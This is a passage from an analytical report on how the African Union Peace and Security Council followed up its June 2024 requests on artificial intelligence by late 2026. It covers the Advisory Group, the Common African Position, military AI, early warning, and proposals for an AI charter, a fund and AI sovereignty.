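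Describing the 2024 session as optimistic also conflicts with Amani Africa's earlier account. In March 2025, the organisation wrote that the session had "most notably" recognised the risks of AI's rapid development "in a regulatory vacuum". Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated the sentence in April 2026, less than two months before the organisation's director called the session optimistic.

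The communiqué contains neither the phrase nor the argument. The Council's requests for new rules imply that the existing ones were not enough. But it did not comment on how fast AI was developing, and it repeatedly told governments to follow humanitarian and human rights law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a legal vacuum.

The March 2025 preview also goes beyond the text elsewhere. It explains the broader Common African Position by noting that Africa is mostly a consumer of AI, and reports that the session stressed the need for African perspectives in global governance. The second claim is a fair inference, since a common position is meant to carry African views into negotiations. The point about consumers is consistent with the communiqué's paragraph on access to products and services, but it is Amani Africa's, not the Council's. The preview also calls the Advisory Group "high-level",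 where the Council wrote "multidisciplinary".

Amani Africa reported that the Council had asked for an assessment of the "adverse impact" of AI on peace and security. The Council's actual request does not include the word "adverse", and it also covers stability, democracy and development. The absence of "adverse" is the most consequential difference because it allows for a finding that AI had helped mediators more than it had harmed them.

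Amani Africa's *March monthly Digest 2025* (2025) and the April 2026 preview quoted the request correctly. But Dersso used the altered version in the 2025 submission on military AI from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights to the UN Secretary-General. The submission presents it, without qualification, as what the Council requested at its 1214th meeting.

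## What was done about the requests by late 2026

By early December 2026, two of the Council's main requests had led to visible results. The Commission had set up the Advisory Group, and a workshop in Kigali had adopted a roadmap for using AI in early warning. The study and the broader Common African Position were still unfinished in April 2026, and neither appears to have come out since. No public result is known for the position on humanitarian law or the framework for military AI.

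| Request of June 2024 | What happened next | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Group | Met in March and December 2025 | At work |
| Report every six months | Council asked for "periodic" reports in April 2026 | No public report known |
| Study of AI's impact | Council told the Commission to speed it up in April 2026 | Unfinished in April 2026 |
| Broader Common African Position | Advisory Group discussed it in December 2025 | Unfinished in April 2026 |
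| Position on humanitarian law | Nothing known | No public result known |
| Framework for military AI | Council backed "meaningful human control" in April 2026 | No public result known |
| Options for governing AI | Council proposed an African charter in March 2025 | No public result known |
| AI for early warning | Workshop adopted a roadmap in November 2025 | Planned, use unconfirmed |
| AI against false information | Council asked for automated detection in April 2025 | No public result known |

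The Commission may have sent the Council papers that neither has published, so the gaps in the table do not prove that nobody did the work. The requests on cyber security, young people and harmonised regulation are even harder to trace, because the Council never said what would count as fulfilling them.

### The Advisory Group

PAPS issued terms of reference for the group in February 2025, according to Amani Africa. On 6 March, PAPS and the Department of Infrastructure and Energy held the group's first meeting, nearly nine months after the Council's request. The African Union newsletter of July 2025 names five members, one for each of the Union's regions: Arielle Kitio Tsamo (Central), Kennedy Javuru (Eastern), Ahmed Abdel Fattah (Northern), Ntando Sipho Tembo (Southern) and Samson Itodo (Western).

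Press reports give a higher number of members, with nine in both TheCable and The Eastleigh Voice's *AU calls for stronger AI regulations to tackle terrorism and political instability*, which describes them as "selected from across Africa". The most likely explanation is that four institutions have seats alongside the five regional experts. The African Union describes the group as including AU departments, the UN and think tanks. Amani Africa lists four such participants at the first meeting: PAPS, the Department of Infrastructure and Energy, the UN's technology office and the co-chair of NeTT4Peace, the think tank network. The newsletter mentions the network and the Cairo peacekeeping centre separately, which would bring the total to ten, but the centre co-chairs the network and probably represented it.

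If this is right, two of the nine seats belong to the Commission departments that the group advises. The Council's secretariat, which is part of the Commission, also serves as the group's secretariat, and the Commission decides whether to renew the group's four-year term. This arrangement is practical because the advice goes straight to the officials who have to act on it, but it leaves the group poorly placed to tell the Council that the Commission is running late.

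The group also drew heavily on people the Council already knew. Of the seven speakers listed in June 2024, Itodo and Javuru became members, two others opened the first meeting as commissioners, and two more came from institutions that took part. The seventh, Uganda's ambassador, had no such link. The newsletter mentions no humanitarian or arms control organisation at the meeting, although the group's tasks include advising on the ethical use of AI in military operations.

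Little of the group's work is public. Two weeks after its first meeting, the Commission's new chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, told the Council's ministers that the group had started work and should provide technical support, particularly on "developing strong AI regulations" (*Statement of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Chairperson of the Commission*, 2025). Amani Africa reports that the members met in Nairobi in December 2025 to discuss AI trends and their future plans.

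By April 2026 Itodo was chairing the group and briefed the Council in that role. The Council noted progress on a policy brief on AI for peace, security and governance. The brief might be a useful first step towards the study, but the Council had not asked for one in 2024.

There is no public evidence of the six-monthly reports. Counting from the June 2024 session, four were due by June 2026 and a fifth in mid-December. The first would have been due before the group existed. The Council does not mention receiving any in its communiqués of March and April 2026.

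The Council's later requests were also less specific about the deadline. In March 2025 it asked for regular updates without repeating the six-month interval, according to Amani Africa. In April 2026 it asked the Commission, working with the Advisory Group, for "periodic reports". In its description of the group, the Commission still promises a report every six months, but the Council's latest wording makes it hard to say when a report would be late.

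### The study and the broader Common African Position

On 16 April 2026, 22 months after the first session, the Council asked the Commission to "expedite the finalization" of both documents. This wording is weak evidence that either AI document was nearly ready, because the Council has used similar words for years about a study on climate change and conflict. It first requested that study in May 2018, asked the Commission to hurry its "finalisation" in April 2022, and was still asking in March 2025, according to Amani Africa's digest for that month.

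The common position was meant for the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. Six months after the summit, the Council repeated its request for the position, and in December 2025 the Advisory Group was still discussing how to develop it. At its 1334th meeting, on 9 March 2026, the Council discussed women's leadership, AI and violence carried out through technology. It asked the Commission, and the Advisory Group in particular, to include issues relating to women in the position, according to the African Union communiqué.

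In June 2024 the Council mentioned women only as beneficiaries of education and business opportunities. In March 2026 it also warned that online harassment and disinformation undermine women's safety and their authority as leaders. It urged governments to include deepfakes and other digital threats in their national plans on women, peace and security. Whitehead (2026) reported for the news site iAfrica that the Union was making much the same call in the autumn.

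It is less clear how widely the Commission should consult before it finishes the position. The day before the April session, Amani Africa suggested that the Advisory Group should speed up the work "in consultation with all AU Member States". The Council asked for speed but did not mention consultation. It had been more careful with the climate study in March 2025, when it told the Commission to take contributions from every member state into account. Consultation would delay the AI position further, but a text that most governments had no part in would carry less weight in negotiations.

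Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly has adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, a subject it had left out of its March 2024 resolution. On 5 November 2026 the Peace and Security Council began a retreat in Addis Ababa with its European Union counterpart, the Political and Security Committee. The four topics were AI governance, maritime security, terrorism, and women, peace and security, according to allAfrica (2026). The two bodies held their formal annual meeting the next day, according to the *Joint Communiqué* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

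Without a common position, the African side at such a meeting could draw on the continental strategy and the Council's own communiqués, but these leave many questions open, such as whether African governments want a ban on any type of weapon.

### The law of war and military AI

The Council's firmest instruction of 2024 was for the Special Rapporteur on cyberspace law to prepare a position on AI and international humanitarian law. The Council did not mention this assignment in either of its 2026 communiqués on AI. In March 2025 and again in April 2026, Amani Africa listed the Council's earlier AI decisions and left the assignment out both times. Almost 30 months have passed since the instruction, twice as long as the position on cyberspace took from the first call to adoption.

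Interest in the subject continued. The Tana Forum's *Tana Outcome Report 2025* (2025) describes a side event on AI in armed conflict that this African security forum organised with the International Committee of the Red Cross. The main points included a "human-centred approach" to military AI and the need for a Common African Position. Participants may have meant either the legal position or the broader one, both of which the Council had already requested in 2024.

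The framework for military operations also made little progress. According to Amani Africa, the Council did not refer to it in March 2025, and instead called for more awareness of how armed groups and other non-state actors might misuse military AI. There was some reason for concern, as Amani Africa had just pointed to armed drones used by Islamic State's West African branch and the jamming of satellite navigation in eastern Congo, although neither necessarily involves AI. A focus on armed groups also leaves out national armies, which have more money to buy military AI.

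In April 2026 the Council went further on principles than it had in June 2024, advocating rules or a charter in line with humanitarian law and "meaningful human control", according to the African Union communiqué. Meaningful human control usually means that a person must have enough information, time and authority to make the real decision about using force. The Council did not define the term or tell anyone to write the rules.

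Amani Africa objected that the Council had not gone far enough on autonomous weapons, drones that act on their own and software that selects targets. The objection is fair because the principle gives little guidance until someone applies it to cases like these. For example, an officer who has twenty seconds to approve a target chosen by software is formally in control, but may have no way of checking whether the target is a fighter or a civilian.

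### Early warning

The Council has returned to early warning more often than to any other use of AI. Before its second AI session, it had called for machine learning and predictive analytics in the Continental Early Warning System (CEWS). In March 2025 it asked the Commission for AI-based systems to detect radicalisation, community violence and emerging conflicts. The following month, at a session on hate crimes and genocide, it asked for tools that staff in the CEWS cyber units would use to automatically detect online disinformation campaigns, especially ethnic or religious ones.

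The clearest result was a joint roadmap for bringing AI into early warning, which officials reviewing CEWS adopted at a technical workshop in Kigali in November 2025, according to Amani Africa. The roadmap covers both the Union and Africa's regional organisations. This matters because regional bodies run their own early warning work, and shared tools are of little use if each body collects different data. Amani Africa gives no budget, timetable or choice of software, so the roadmap shows little more than agreement on a plan.

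Five months later the Council asked the Commission to "progressively integrate" AI into CEWS for data collection, risk mapping, scenario building and prediction. It also asked the Commission to take account of ethics and of its limited capacity, which the June 2024 request had not done. The new request suggests that much of the work had not yet been done.

In March 2025, Youssouf had told ministers that AI was already "enabling authorities to intervene before violence erupts", but he named no place where this had happened. Amani Africa reported that month that Mali works with the Water, Peace and Security Partnership, which uses AI to predict conflicts over scarce water. This is not an African Union system, and Amani Africa did not report whether the predictions had prevented any violence.

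The Council also began planning to monitor harm from AI itself, which it had left out in 2024. In March 2025 it proposed an AU Watch Center to follow AI developments and keep governments informed about their effects on peace and security. A year later it urged the Commission to build a narrower system inside CEWS to track risks to women, peace and security from the use of AI by governments and others. This system would be similar to what Amani Africa had proposed before the first session, but would cover only one area. The Council did not mention the Watch Center in April 2026, and neither is known to be operating.

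### A charter, a fund and AI sovereignty

The Council has held two ministerial sessions on AI, each of which produced new proposals. Morocco chaired the first, the 1267th meeting, on 20 March 2025, standing in for The Gambia. Besides the Watch Center, the Council asked the Commission to draft an African Charter on AI with a section on the peaceful use of AI. It also wanted a centre of excellence to assess threats, a Pan-African academy, a network of national AI centres, training programmes and an African Fund for AI, according to Amani Africa.

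A charter could bring together the governance options the Council requested in 2024. But if the Commission drafts it as a treaty, governments will have to ratify it, and the Malabo Convention took almost nine years to enter into force. By April 2026 the Council had also softened its request, speaking in favour of "frameworks/charter" without asking the Commission to draft anything.

Amani Africa criticised the Council for adding these measures while earlier decisions were pending, and for overlooking the Continental AI Strategy and other existing work. The Council welcomed the strategy in April 2026 and asked governments to implement it faster. Amani Africa also wrote that the Council had left AI's potential in mediation "unexplored". A year later, however, Amani Africa listed preventive diplomacy among the areas where the Council had wanted to use AI at that same session. Youssouf did raise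 mediation, suggesting that software could map each side's interests and grievances.

Ethiopia chaired the second ministerial session, the 1339th meeting, on 16 April 2026. The Council's main new theme was AI sovereignty, meaning African control over the technology and everything it depends on. In 2024 the Council had sought access to AI products and services. It now also wanted electricity, computing power, good data and technical skills, so that Africans could build their own systems, including in African languages. This would be expensive, since Amani Africa puts the continent's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 1 per cent.

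The Council's main proposal for meeting the cost was the African Fund for AI, which would pay for infrastructure and start-ups, with particular support for companies led by young people. It asked the Commission to speed up the fund's creation but did not specify an amount or any contributors. It directed the Commission only to "explore" a centre of excellence.

The Council also supported industrial policies that promote keeping data within Africa, transferring technology and disclosing source code. Foreign companies have little reason to disclose their code unless access to African markets depends on it, and a single government has much less bargaining power than 55 acting together. Keeping data in Africa could protect people from exploitation by foreign firms, but it could also make the data easier for their own countries' security services to reach. Amani Africa pointed out that the Council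 had no comprehensive human rights framework for facial recognition, biometric surveillance and similar tools.

The new proposals may partly reflect who chaired the Council. Morocco promoted its own AI research centre at the June 2024 session, and in March 2025 the Council called for national centres across the continent. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, became the Union's champion for AI two months before the 2026 session, where the head of the Ethiopian AI institute gave a briefing. The Council then commended governments for setting up specialised AI institutions. The evidence is circumstantial, but the chair's influence would help explain why new institutions kept appearing while older requests slipped. The chair changes every month and members also leave the Council, as Morocco did soon after its session, so few governments have a lasting reason to follow up on a study requested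 under another chair.

The problem extends beyond AI. Days after the March 2025 session, the Council's committee of experts held a workshop on better ways to implement, monitor and evaluate the Council's decisions.
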